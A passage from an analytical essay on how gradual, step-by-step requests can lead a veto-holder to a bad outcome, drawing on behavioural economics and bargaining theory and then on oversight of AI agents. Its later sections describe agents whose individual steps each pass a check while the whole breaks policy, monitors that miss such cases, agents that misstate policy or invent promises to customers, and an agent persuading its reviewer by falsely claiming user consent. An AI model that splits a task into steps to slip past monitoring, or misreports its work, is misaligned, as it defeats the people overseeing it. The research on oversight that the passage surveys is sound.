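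Starting with a large request can also help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1975 that people agree more often to a moderate request if they have just refused an enormous one. This finding and the one about starting small both concern a pair of requests, usually for a favour, and neither shows that someone's standards keep falling over a long series.

### The watchdogs and the pennies

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) described an experiment that seemed to show this. Participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. She earned 4% of every estimate she approved and nothing for those she rejected. There was a 10% chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate she had approved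 was too far off.

The jar always held about $10. For half of the 76 participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14, passing the 10% limit in the fourth round. From round 11, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved them 52% of the time, and the other group 24%. In a second experiment with 74 people, the approval rates for the first two inflated rounds were 43% and 12%.

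Even taken at face value, these results supported the idea of a lulled reviewer less than they seemed to. Approving a $14 estimate earned a participant 56 cents, and the expected penalty was 50 cents. A participant who cared only about money therefore had a slight reason to sign something she knew was false, whereas a real reviewer usually loses by approving a bad step.

The participants may also have changed their minds about how much money was in the jar instead of lowering their standards. In the second experiment, Gino and Bazerman asked them for their own estimates and paid them for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. The first group seems to have taken the earlier estimates partly as information, although its average guess was still well below $14.

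The results are now in serious doubt. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected and held the data for their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He gave no figures. He also reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments and that he never had access to the raw data.

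*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues, 2020) also failed to find the effect among professional reviewers. The study gave auditors a scenario in which a company's finance staff decide whether to misreport earnings. The auditors reacted the same way whether or not a minor breach of the rules came first. They saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a harsh tone. But in a companion experiment, finance executives were willing to misreport when the tone was kind, whether or not a minor breach had come first, so the auditors had associated fraud with the wrong tone.

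This is not a direct test of gradual approval, because the auditors judged a situation described to them and had not themselves approved a series of worsening accounts. Although the small breach did not make them less vigilant, it is concerning that it did not make them more so.

The claim that gradual escalation lowers a reviewer's standards is therefore plausible but poorly supported, and an approval process should not depend on it. One failed replication and one scenario study cannot rule out a small effect. But gradual escalation is worth guarding against whether or not the claim is true, because the manager who approves a $9 increase every month ends up paying $216 a month more after two years, even if her standards never change.

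## What if each step is judged apart from the others?

A veto-holder who judges each change by itself, rather than the state it would produce, can reach an outcome she would have rejected outright, even if her preferences are consistent and settled and she refuses every loss she sees. The guarantee for a lone veto-holder does not apply in this case because it requires her to compare whole states.

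Judging each step apart from the others is a different mistake from myopia, because the manager ignores what came before as well as what may come later. A myopic manager still reads the whole contract as it would stand, including the clauses she has already accepted.

### Two good changes that make a bad contract

Two of the changes the cleaning company proposed to the draft were advance payment in return for a weekly visit, and a cap on damages in return for clean windows. We can measure each contract by what the manager would pay per month to have it instead of the draft.

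| Contract | Value to the manager |
|---|---|
| Draft | $0 |
| Advance payment and extra visit | $60 |
| Damage cap and clean windows | $40 |
| Both changes | −$150 |

Each change is an improvement on its own, but together they leave the firm with no payment to hold back if the damage exceeds the cap.

A manager who compares whole contracts accepts whichever change comes first and refuses the other. If she asks only whether each change is good in itself, she in effect compares each one with the draft, so she accepts both, in either order, and ends up $150 a month worse off than at the start.

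Call the changes $a$ and $b$. The value of having both is

$$u(a) + u(b) + i,$$

where $i$ is the *interaction* between them, here −$250. Two changes that are each good alone leave her worse off than the draft whenever the interaction is negative and larger than the two gains combined. If interactions are always zero, the gains simply add up and judging steps apart does no harm. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) calls such preferences additive and context-independent, and relies on departures from them to tell whether a person is judging choices separately or together.

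A tolerance limits how much a veto-holder can lose in each step, but when each step is judged apart from the others, two steps together can do harm of any size. A proposer needs to know of only one dangerous combination to exploit this, while listing them all in advance is hard because 20 possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Judging steps apart can also lead the manager to refuse two changes that she would like together. Giving the cleaners a key is a risk with no benefit if they come during office hours, and moving their visits to the night is useless if they have no key.

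### The same gamble twice

Economists call this habit *narrow bracketing*, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a pair of gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to look at two decisions and then answer both:

- a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and otherwise nothing (B);
- a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing (D).

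Of the participants, 73% chose A in the first decision and D in the second, and only 3% chose B and C. A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. Economists call the first combination *dominated*, because the second has the same chances and leaves people $10 better off whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations side by side, all of them chose B and C.

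B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome, so the students faced the same gamble twice. In the first decision, most of them gave up $10 on average to avoid it. In the second, most of them took it, although avoiding it would have cost nothing on average. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by a tendency to play safe with gains and take risks to escape losses.

Suppose someone starts with B and C from the same set of gambles, and a proposer offers to swap B for A and then C for D. If she shares the majority's preferences and judges each swap alone, she accepts both and ends with A and D, which nobody chose in the direct comparison. However, the students had no starting position to give up, and people who had one might accept fewer swaps.

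In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in London with real money, at about a hundredth of the original stakes. They also offered the original gambles and some new ones to a representative sample of Americans, who made hypothetical choices. In each setting, some people made the two decisions separately and others chose among the four possible combinations.

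| Setting | Chose the dominated pair when deciding separately | Chose it when shown combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, original gambles, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Survey, original gambles | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, gambles with gains of up to $1,600 | 40% | 3% |
| Survey, gambles with gains of up to $600 | 50% | 29% |

The laboratory figure of 28% is less than half of the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small real stakes. When the same small amounts were hypothetical, 34% chose the dominated pair, so real money made little difference. With hypothetical amounts a hundred times larger, the share rose to 54%. Showing people the combinations nearly eliminated the mistake in three of the four comparisons. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for the fourth, where many people chose the worse pair even when they could see it was worse.

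They also tested a version closer to a series of approvals, with the two decisions on separate screens and other tasks in between. For one pair of gambles, 44% chose the dominated combination on separate screens and 53% on the same screen. For another pair, the figures were 43% and 36%, respectively. Separation therefore made no consistent difference, which suggests that many people judge decisions apart even when both are in front of them. But everyone had to read all the decisions before answering any, whereas a veto-holder often answers the first proposal before she has seen the second.

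Judging gambles separately can leave even a person with ordinary risk preferences worse off. Suppose she would pay up to $10 to avoid a gamble over gains, but only $2 to avoid the same gamble with a fixed sum taken off every outcome. She can avoid the first for $9 and the second for $3. If she judges the offers separately, she pays the $9 and declines to pay the $3. If she had done the opposite, she would have faced the same risk with $6 more. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a pair exists for any narrow bracketer (someone who judges each choice separately), unless adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes what she would pay to avoid a gamble. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the result to people who judge some choices together and others apart. In its model, anyone who brackets in a nontrivial way will sometimes pick a dominated combination.

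These experiments show that people often fail to combine their choices, but not how many people judge every choice in isolation, which is called narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman (2020) point out in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that the paired gambles cannot prove narrow bracketing wrong and don't show how people who avoid the dominated pair think. In their own three experiments, participants divided money between investments, shared money among people, or shopped for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Narrow bracketing best described 73% of participants and full combination 14%, with few in between. Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing may be a shortcut people use to simplify decisions.

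### Workflows in which every step passes

Companies can do the same in software by giving each step of a task its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail when several AI agents handle a case in turn. In a *compositional policy violation*, every step follows its own rules, but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy that governs it.

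In one of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years before it quotes a price. The first document to arrive shows losses of $210,000. An agent correctly finds that this is below the limit and sends the account for an automatic quote. A second document then adds a $75,000 claim from the same five years, bringing the total to $285,000. No later step repeats the comparison, so the insurer quotes a price without the manager's review.

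In another example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the single-purchase limit, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit. Nothing checks the daily total, whereas the insurer did check the right total, though too early.

A check that judges each step alone can't enforce a limit on the total, however accurate it is. For example, a $90 purchase might be allowed as an agent's first of the day but break the daily cap after two others. A check based only on the purchase produces the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Lowering the limit per purchase doesn't solve this, because the agent can make more purchases. To enforce the cap, the check needs a running total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a shared ledger for a larger version of the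 problem, in which fifty agents may each order up to $50,000 of goods but their employer can bear only $250,000 of exposure in a day.

Kurady and colleagues describe two further types of violation. In the first, an insurance application has four irregularities, and any application with three or more must go to someone senior. One step marks two addresses as the same property, another marks a claim as a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Only one irregularity remains, so the application doesn't go to senior review. Any of these decisions alone would have left three irregularities, enough to require that review.

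The other type involves a series of summaries. For example, an application might contain five facts that together call for closer review. Each agent summarises the previous agent's summary and leaves out a little, until the underwriter receives a file with only one of the five facts and approves the application. She reads the file carefully, but it no longer describes the actual state of the case. Comparing whole states protects a veto-holder only if the descriptions she receives are complete enough.

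An outcome can break the company's policy without being one the company would have rejected outright. The company might prefer three useful purchases and a $20 overspend to no purchases at all. Kurady and colleagues focus on ordinary workflows where nobody intends a violation, so their cases are mostly drift. They cite work by Ahad and colleagues on deliberate attacks, in which each part of a plan can pass several safety filters even though the whole plan breaks security rules.

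*Compositional Policy Violations* offers a taxonomy with constructed examples and does not measure how often such violations happen. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example from mobile networks, in which a scheduling agent gradually lowers the priority of emergency services' traffic. Each change passes a local check, but the network then fails to restore the service within the required time.

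*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports measurements from simulated office and programming tasks. In its simplest example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Reading a file and sending an email are each ordinary, but together they can leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared several monitors on 72 recorded runs, 38 of which they had labelled as violations.

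| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge that sees one step at a time | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 |
| AI judge that also sees the last three actions | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 |
| Monitor that tracks the agent's accumulated access and actions | 36 of 38 | 4 of 34 |

The third monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It also uses earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. Showing the AI judge a few recent actions helped little and raised more false alarms.

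However, the comparison favours the third monitor because Dhodapkar and Pishori defined violations using the same record of data, tools and reversibility. Under their rules, an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email has committed a violation even if the email contains none of that data. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks counted as violations. An AI judge that let a harmless email through would lose marks for a reasonable answer. The results support keeping track of earlier steps, but doing so probably helps less than they suggest.

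### Judging only the final answer

An agent's final message can leave out much of what it did, so a reviewer who reads only that message to avoid these problems may miss some of the steps. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how much an AI judge misses when it sees only the final message.

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always handles refund requests correctly. A program made 300 faulty runs, each by adding one fault to a correct run, such as removing the check that a customer was eligible for a refund. Each fault was therefore known, and each faulty run had a correct original for comparison. Another 100 runs had no fault. One judge saw the customer's request and the agent's final reply. A second judge, using the same AI model, saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

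Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the reply read the same text in these faulty runs as in the correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore scores a judge by subtracting the share of correct originals it flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. A judge that cannot tell the two apart scores zero, even if it flags many faulty runs.

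| Fault | Judge sees only the reply | Judge checks every step |
|---|---|---|
| Four types that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | 100 points |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message | 66 points | 96 points |
| Agent adds an invented promise to the reply | 16 points | 18 points |

The judge that checked the steps flagged none of the 100 fault-free runs, while the other judge flagged 33. But the step-checking judge did not check everything it saw. In one run, the agent followed the procedure and then told the customer it had also cancelled a subscription, which no earlier step mentioned. The judge went through all the steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. Of the four versions of this invented promise, the judge caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

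When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its score on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 100 points to 69. Telling it to check each step did not help when it could see only the reply.

The pattern was less clear when an AI model, not a script, did the support work. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker. The judge that checked the steps flagged six of the 13 and four of the 47. An agent's reply usually shows that it stopped early, so the value of seeing the steps depends on which mistakes agents make. These results come from one small model and one simulated workplace, but no judge of any size could detect a fault that doesn't change anything it sees.

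In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used the same method on agents that work with patients' records, with six AI judges and 416 faulty runs. Judges that saw only the final answer scored about zero on faults that left it unchanged, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs. When told to examine each step, the judges scored 46 points if they could also see the agent's actions, and 81 if they could see what the records system had returned as well. Seeing what the system returned also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. Adding the agent's own reasoning did not improve scores overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a patient's results.

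Mohammadi and Ghafouri both introduced one wrong step into each run. Their experiments show that a judge needs to see the steps, but don't test whether it would detect that several acceptable steps add up to a harmful result. A judge could do well on their tests by examining each step separately, but that would not be enough to catch the third $90 purchase.

Agents also reach apparently good outcomes by improper means when nobody has introduced a fault. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three AI models on a customer-service test that scores whether the agent completed the task. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of shop or airline task, involved a violation such as breaking company policy or misstating it to the customer. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5 made most of these judgements, including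 those about its own runs, and a manual review of 131 cases also found flaws in the test.

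## What if each approval makes the next refusal more costly?

If the only rival cleaning company is gone by the time the manager considers the fourth change, her only alternative to the new contract is an office that nobody cleans. Even if she reads every clause, ranks every contract consistently and dislikes the change, she may still have good reason to accept it.

Once refusing harms her, the guarantee for a lone veto-holder no longer holds, and she will accept any loss smaller than that harm. A proposer can then lead her to worse and worse outcomes by keeping the loss from each step below the harm from refusing. If her earlier approvals have made refusing more harmful, he can ask for more at each step.

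### Rákosi's salami

Political writers call this *salami tactics*. In Hungary's 1945 elections, the Communists won 17% of the vote and the Smallholders, a democratic party, won 56.5%. Within a few years the Communists controlled the country. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in a lecture on 29 February 1952, published in Hungarian as *Népi demokráciánk útja* (Rákosi, 1952) and in English as *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952). TIME magazine reported his method as "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami". The Communists first asked only for state control of the banks, and later for the nationalisation of the three biggest. In industry they began with state management of the mines, extended it to the largest machinery plants, and ended with nationalisation.

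Rákosi made one exception, insisting from the first day on sole control of the Ministry of the Interior, which ran the secret police. He also acknowledged that nobody could have mounted an armed revolt while Soviet troops were in the country. Refusing was therefore already dangerous for his coalition partners, so they could not choose freely between each demand and the status quo.

The salami image is older than the lecture by Rákosi, who is often credited with coining the phrase. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's first citation, from TIME's Latin American edition of June 1947. People in Budapest were then saying that "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". He may already have been using the phrase, or he may have adopted a joke about him.

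It is also doubtful that Rákosi followed a plan. According to the introduction to *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from Mark Mazower's *Dark Continent* (1998), Mazower thinks commentators imposed the pattern in hindsight on muddled, opportunistic events. If he is right, the Communist takeovers were less planned than Rákosi's lecture suggests.

The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. A government can credibly threaten war over an invasion, but hardly over a patrol that strays across a border. An opponent can therefore begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" (quoted in Maass 2021, *Salami Tactics*) and gradually increase the intrusion. If it meets resistance, it can pretend the trespass was a mistake and withdraw without embarrassment. A defender who lets several small violations pass will find it harder to convince anyone that the next one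 matters.

### Ten demands for nine

Suppose a defender holds 100 units of land. If it goes to war, it ends up with 10 units fewer than it held when the war began. A challenger demands 9 units, then 9 more, and so on.

| Demand | Defender holds | If it concedes | If it fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Second | 91 | 82 | 81 |
| Fifth | 64 | 55 | 54 |
| Tenth | 19 | 10 | 9 |

At each step, conceding leaves the defender one unit better off than fighting, so it concedes ten times and ends with 10 units. It would have fought a single demand for 90 units, because fighting would have left it with 90 and conceding with only 10.

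The losses add up as they do for a veto-holder who overlooks small ones, but this defender notices and resents every loss, so measuring them more carefully won't help. Making war less damaging helps only to a limited extent. Even if the defender lost only 5 units by fighting, the challenger could take more than 90 units through 23 demands of 4 units each.

This defender is myopic because it treats each demand as the last. If it had foreseen all ten, it would have fought over the first and kept 90 units. This assumes that one war would settle the matter for good. If the challenger could return after every war, the defender would lose 100 units by fighting ten times, compared with 90 by conceding ten times.

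### A defender who sees it coming

Foresight would have saved that defender, but it does not always prevent a gradual loss of land. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that look ahead and know each other's strength and costs of war. Each year the challenger proposes a division of the land between them, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the land permanently. The defender's chance of winning depends on the land it held before the latest demand, because the challenger has not yet had time to turn its new gains into military strength. If the defender gives up land, its chance of winning is lower the following year.

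Let $h$ be the defender's share of the land, $w(h)$ its chance of winning, $c$ the cost of a war, and $\delta$ the weight it gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. All the land is worth 1 a year, so holding it forever is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. The challenger can push the defender down to the share $h'$ at which

$$\frac{w(h)}{1-\delta} - c = h' + \delta\left(\frac{w(h')}{1-\delta} - c\right).$$

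The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the value of one peaceful year with a smaller share, followed by a war with worse odds. That later war does not happen, because the next demand again leaves the defender exactly as well off as fighting would.

In the simplest case, the defender's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The equation then gives a slice of $c(1-\delta)^2$ each year. If a war costs as much as a year's benefit from all the land ($c = 1$) and $\delta = 0.9$, each slice is a hundredth of the land. A defender that starts with half has a tenth left after 40 years. The expected benefit of fighting is then no greater than the cost of the war, so the defender gives up the rest.

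The defender ends with nothing, but the slow decline is still worth 4 to it because it enjoys its shrinking share for decades. Fighting at the start is also worth 4, and keeping half the land forever would be worth 5. If the challenger demanded everything in the first year, accepting would be worth 0, so the defender would reject the demand and fight. Yet it makes no mistake in accepting the gradual path to the same outcome. Compared with keeping its half in peace, it loses 1, the same amount it would have lost by fighting. The myopic defender, by contrast, ended 80 units worse off than if it had fought at once.

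This reasoning applies only to someone who benefits from the intermediate steps. The cleaning contract binds nobody until the last signature, so the manager gains nothing from the earlier versions. If she foresaw the final contract and thought it worse than losing the cleaners today, she would have no reason to accept the first change.

### When the demands stop

How far the challenger gets depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. The figures below follow from Fearon's formulas, with the same cost of war and the same discounting, for two states that start with half the land each.

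| Fall in the defender's chance of winning when it loses 10 points of land | First demand | Share the defender ends with | Value of the path to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points, with no further demands | 40% | 4 |
| 5 points | 1.8 points, then smaller ones | 30% | 4 |
| 10 points | 1 point, then the same each year | nothing | 4 |
| 15 points | 0.7 points, then larger ones | nothing | 4 |

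The defender values all four paths equally, although they end very differently. It resists more when land brings power, so the first demand shrinks from 10 points to less than 1, but smaller demands do not mean a better final outcome.

Scholars of international relations call the second case *defence dominance*. The defender's strength falls more slowly than its territory, so it becomes more willing to fight as it loses land. When it holds 30% of the land, it still has a 40% chance of winning and will concede no more. In the last case, *offence dominance*, the defender's strength falls faster than its territory with every concession, and nothing stops the decline. The same logic can apply to the challenger, even though it makes all the demands. If it began with less than 30% of the land under offence dominance, it would have to hand over more each year to keep the other side from attacking,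 until it had almost none.

Farsighted committees were safer when voting had no fixed end, but that does not protect Fearon's defender, because it cannot keep what it has just by saying no. Fearon conjectures that if both sides had to agree to any change, a division that neither would go to war to overturn should last, because whoever stood to lose from a change could veto it.

### A step that changes too much

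Gradual concession works only if each concession is small. In the example where strength equals territory, if land could change hands only in pieces of more than a tenth, the defender would fight over the first one, because war would be worth more to it than keeping the rest forever.

A thin slice can also be too important to give up. Suppose the border runs near a river, and losing a narrow strip on its own bank, only a hundredth of the land, would cut the defender's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. If the defender gives up the strip, it gets 0.49 this year and faces a position next year in which fighting is worth only 1. Conceding is therefore worth about 1.4, while fighting now is worth 4. If the challenger could promise to take the strip and then stop, the defender would accept, because 49% of the land forever is worth 4.9. But the challenger cannot make that promise binding, and both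 sides know that it would use its new strength.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars and wars that start because striking first brings an advantage. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power would grow in a single period by more than a war would waste. If each side loses 1 by fighting, war wastes 2 in total. The challenger can secure 4 by fighting today, or 7 by fighting next year if it gets the strip. That 7 is worth 6.3 today, so the challenger gains 2.3, which is more than the 2 that war would waste.

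No bribe can then keep the peace. Even if the challenger offered the defender all the territory's income for a year, it could credibly promise only 3 after that, because it could take the other 7 by force. The offer would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, which is less than 4. A proposer who wants to keep advancing therefore has to avoid steps that shift power abruptly, even if they seem to take little.

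A real defender may not know whether more demands will follow. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s in the hope of satisfying Germany. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was ready to believe that this might be a first step in an eastward expansion, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. It took Hitler's occupation of what was left of Czechoslovakia to convince Britain that it could not accommodate him. Britain had learned something about its opponent from each concession, but each one had also given up territory.

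### Claims that are hard to see

Unlike the defenders above, real defenders often don't know exactly what the other side is taking. A government may not know whether a new installation on a disputed island is civilian or military, and a regulator sees only an estimate of what a factory emits. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) models a claimant who decides how much to take and a responder who sees a noisy signal of the claim, then accepts it or starts a costly conflict.

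In a single round, the claimant takes the most the responder would concede rather than fight. The responder still fights sometimes, because if it never did, the claimant would take more. The risk of conflict grows as the responder's signal of the claim's size gets less precise. Wolitzky calculates that, with normally distributed errors, the two sides avoid conflict at most 38% of the time when the typical error is as large as the whole amount at stake. The claimant can't reduce the risk by announcing that its claim is modest, because it would say the same of a large one.

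The responder may be able to enforce a limit over many rounds. Schelling thought that deterrence needed trip wires, and Wolitzky shows how one can work. The claimant takes a modest share, and the responder rejects the claim whenever the signal crosses an agreed threshold. If the responder lets a crossing pass, both sides treat deterrence as finished, and from then on the claimant demands everything and the responder rejects everything. The responder therefore has a reason to refuse, because letting one crossing pass would leave it far worse off than a single conflict would.

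Schelling wrote that the United States could not let the Soviet Union take California and still convince the Soviets that they could not take Oregon, Washington and eventually Cambridge on the same principle.

The trip wire works only if the claimant sees the signal too. If only the responder knows that the signal crossed the line, it can ignore the violation without anyone noticing. The claimant then has no reason to hold back, at least if both sides base their expectations on events they can both observe. Wolitzky concludes that a responder can gain by committing to publish what it knows. When firms and governments conceal cyberattacks to avoid the awkward question of how to respond, they make future attacks harder to deter.

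Even a well-placed line may only postpone the conflict. Wolitzky proves that if rejecting a claim starts a conflict that nobody can end, the probability of conflict approaches one over time. If the risk ever became negligible, the claimant would take more. In Fearon's model, war never breaks out while power shifts smoothly, but the defender in that model sees every demand perfectly.

### How the United States took Florida

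Maass defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*. In a fait accompli, a state changes the situation without asking, and its rival must either accept the change or take on the burden of reversing it. The United States took Florida from Spain this way. It annexed the area around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. General Andrew Jackson captured all but one of the remaining Spanish forts in 1818, and Spain agreed to cede the territory the following year. Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive and finds all of them in this case.

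| Condition | Florida |
|---|---|
| Retaliation would be costly for the rival | Spain feared that a war would finish off its empire, where rebels were already winning in South America |
| The rival is unlikely to reverse the change | Local revolts destroyed Spanish authority, and Spain could not spare the troops to restore it |
| The change is cheap to make | One American agent encouraged the revolt in West Florida, and another gathered 79 men who seized Amelia Island |
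| The state can calm the rival's fear of further losses | American presidents blamed renegades, claimed self-defence and offered Spain a firm border further west |
| The state expects further gains | American leaders wanted all of Florida, and six years after accepting the border they tried to move it |

Spain's position got worse as the series went on. John Quincy Adams, the US secretary of state, warned the Spanish negotiator that without an early agreement "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us". But much of Spain's weakness came from a civil war at home and revolts elsewhere in its empire, so the case is imperfect evidence that the slices themselves made refusal more damaging to Spain. Maass also chose Florida, along with Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine, because it fitted the model closely, so the two cases illustrate the conditions but are not a strong test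 of them.

Spain also lacked a veto-holder's right to approve a step in advance, which is much more valuable than the right to object after someone has taken it. A veto-holder can refuse by leaving things as they are, but Spain could refuse only by sending soldiers to recapture a fort.

### Refusing an improvement

A veto-holder may protect her later position by refusing a proposal she likes. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) study two rounds of bargaining. A policy accepted in the first round becomes the status quo in the second, and an election between the rounds may replace both the proposer and the veto-holder.

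Suppose the district now spends $5 million, and the voter whose ideal school budget is $4 million holds the veto. A thrifty board proposes $4 million. Next year, however, a board that wants $8 million will take over, and the veto may pass to someone whose ideal is $6 million. The new veto-holder would accept up to $7 million if the budget were still $5 million, but up to $8 million if it had fallen to $4 million. The cut would make her more dissatisfied with the current budget, so the new board could exploit her more easily.

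As in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, let the voter's loss be the square of the distance from her ideal, and suppose she cares equally about both years. If she is certain to lose the veto, accepting brings a loss of 0 this year and 16 next year, while refusing brings 1 and 9, so she should refuse even though the budget is the one she wants. If the chance of losing the veto is below one in four, she should accept, because she would probably be able to defend the lower budget herself. Refusing is sure to leave her worse off this year, and it benefits her overall only if power changes hands as she fears.

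Some real opponents of reform have reasoned similarly. In 1969 Britain's Labour government tried to restrict the voting rights of hereditary members of the House of Lords and weaken the House's power to delay laws. Left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the House helped to defeat the plan. One of them, Michael Foot, feared that reform would make the House more legitimate and longer-lived. Most hereditary peers then kept their seats for another thirty years, and the House still exists. In 2009 a coalition of American environmental groups opposed a bill to limit greenhouse gases, asking how anyone would mobilise the public for stronger measures once politicians had declared the problem solved.

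Foresight can also lead a veto-holder to accept a proposal that she dislikes. Suppose the free-spending board is already in office, the budget is $5 million, and the voter is sure to lose her veto next year. If the board offers $6 million now and the voter accepts, that will be the next veto-holder's ideal budget, so she will refuse any increase. The voter then loses 4 in each year, or 8 in total, compared with 10 if she refuses and the budget rises to $7 million next year. A myopic voter would turn the offer down. Buisseret and Bernhardt point out that a proposer can exploit such fears to win more extreme policies than a myopic veto-holder would accept. A farsighted veto-holder may even end up worse off than a myopic one, because she cannot commit to refusing such policies.

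## Are the people who approve AI agents' steps exposed?

People who approve an AI agent's steps one by one are exposed, mainly because they let harmful steps through and because a request seldom shows what the steps add up to. Refusing a step can also leave reviewers worse off once a change is half finished. It is much less clear whether they have circular or shifting preferences. Most of the experiments mix bad requests with harmless ones, so they can show that one of the five conditions fails, but not how far a proposer could lead someone by exploiting that failure.

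### How Claude Code asks for approval

Claude Code can read and search a project's files without asking. In manual mode, it asks the user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agent writes the short description that the user sees with each command. When an AI model reviews the agent's actions instead, Anthropic removes the descriptions that a human reviewer would still see. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed.

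A user who always allows a narrow command, such as running a tool that tidies up code, gives up little control. But a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The user no longer holds a veto over the steps these settings cover, because the agent never asks her to approve them.

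Developers can also do more than veto an agent's steps. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. A developer who can ask for a different plan doesn't have to settle for the better of two options the agent chose.

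### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Such high rates could come from either careful or careless review. If one request in a hundred were harmful, someone who refused every harmful request and nothing else would approve 99%, while someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. To judge how carefully people review, we need to know what share of the harmful requests they refuse.

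Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people have more opinions about a whole course of action than about its individual steps. The rejection rate doesn't measure care either, since a user may reject a sound plan because she has thought of a better one.

People approve fewer steps by hand as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, that share passes 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to be replacing approval with supervision. An interruption can prevent the next step, but unlike a veto, it comes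 after the agent has already taken some steps.

### Letting harmful steps through

In the largest test of how many harmful requests people refuse, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

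The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at their own computers. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the AI reviewer the default. Still, the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them.

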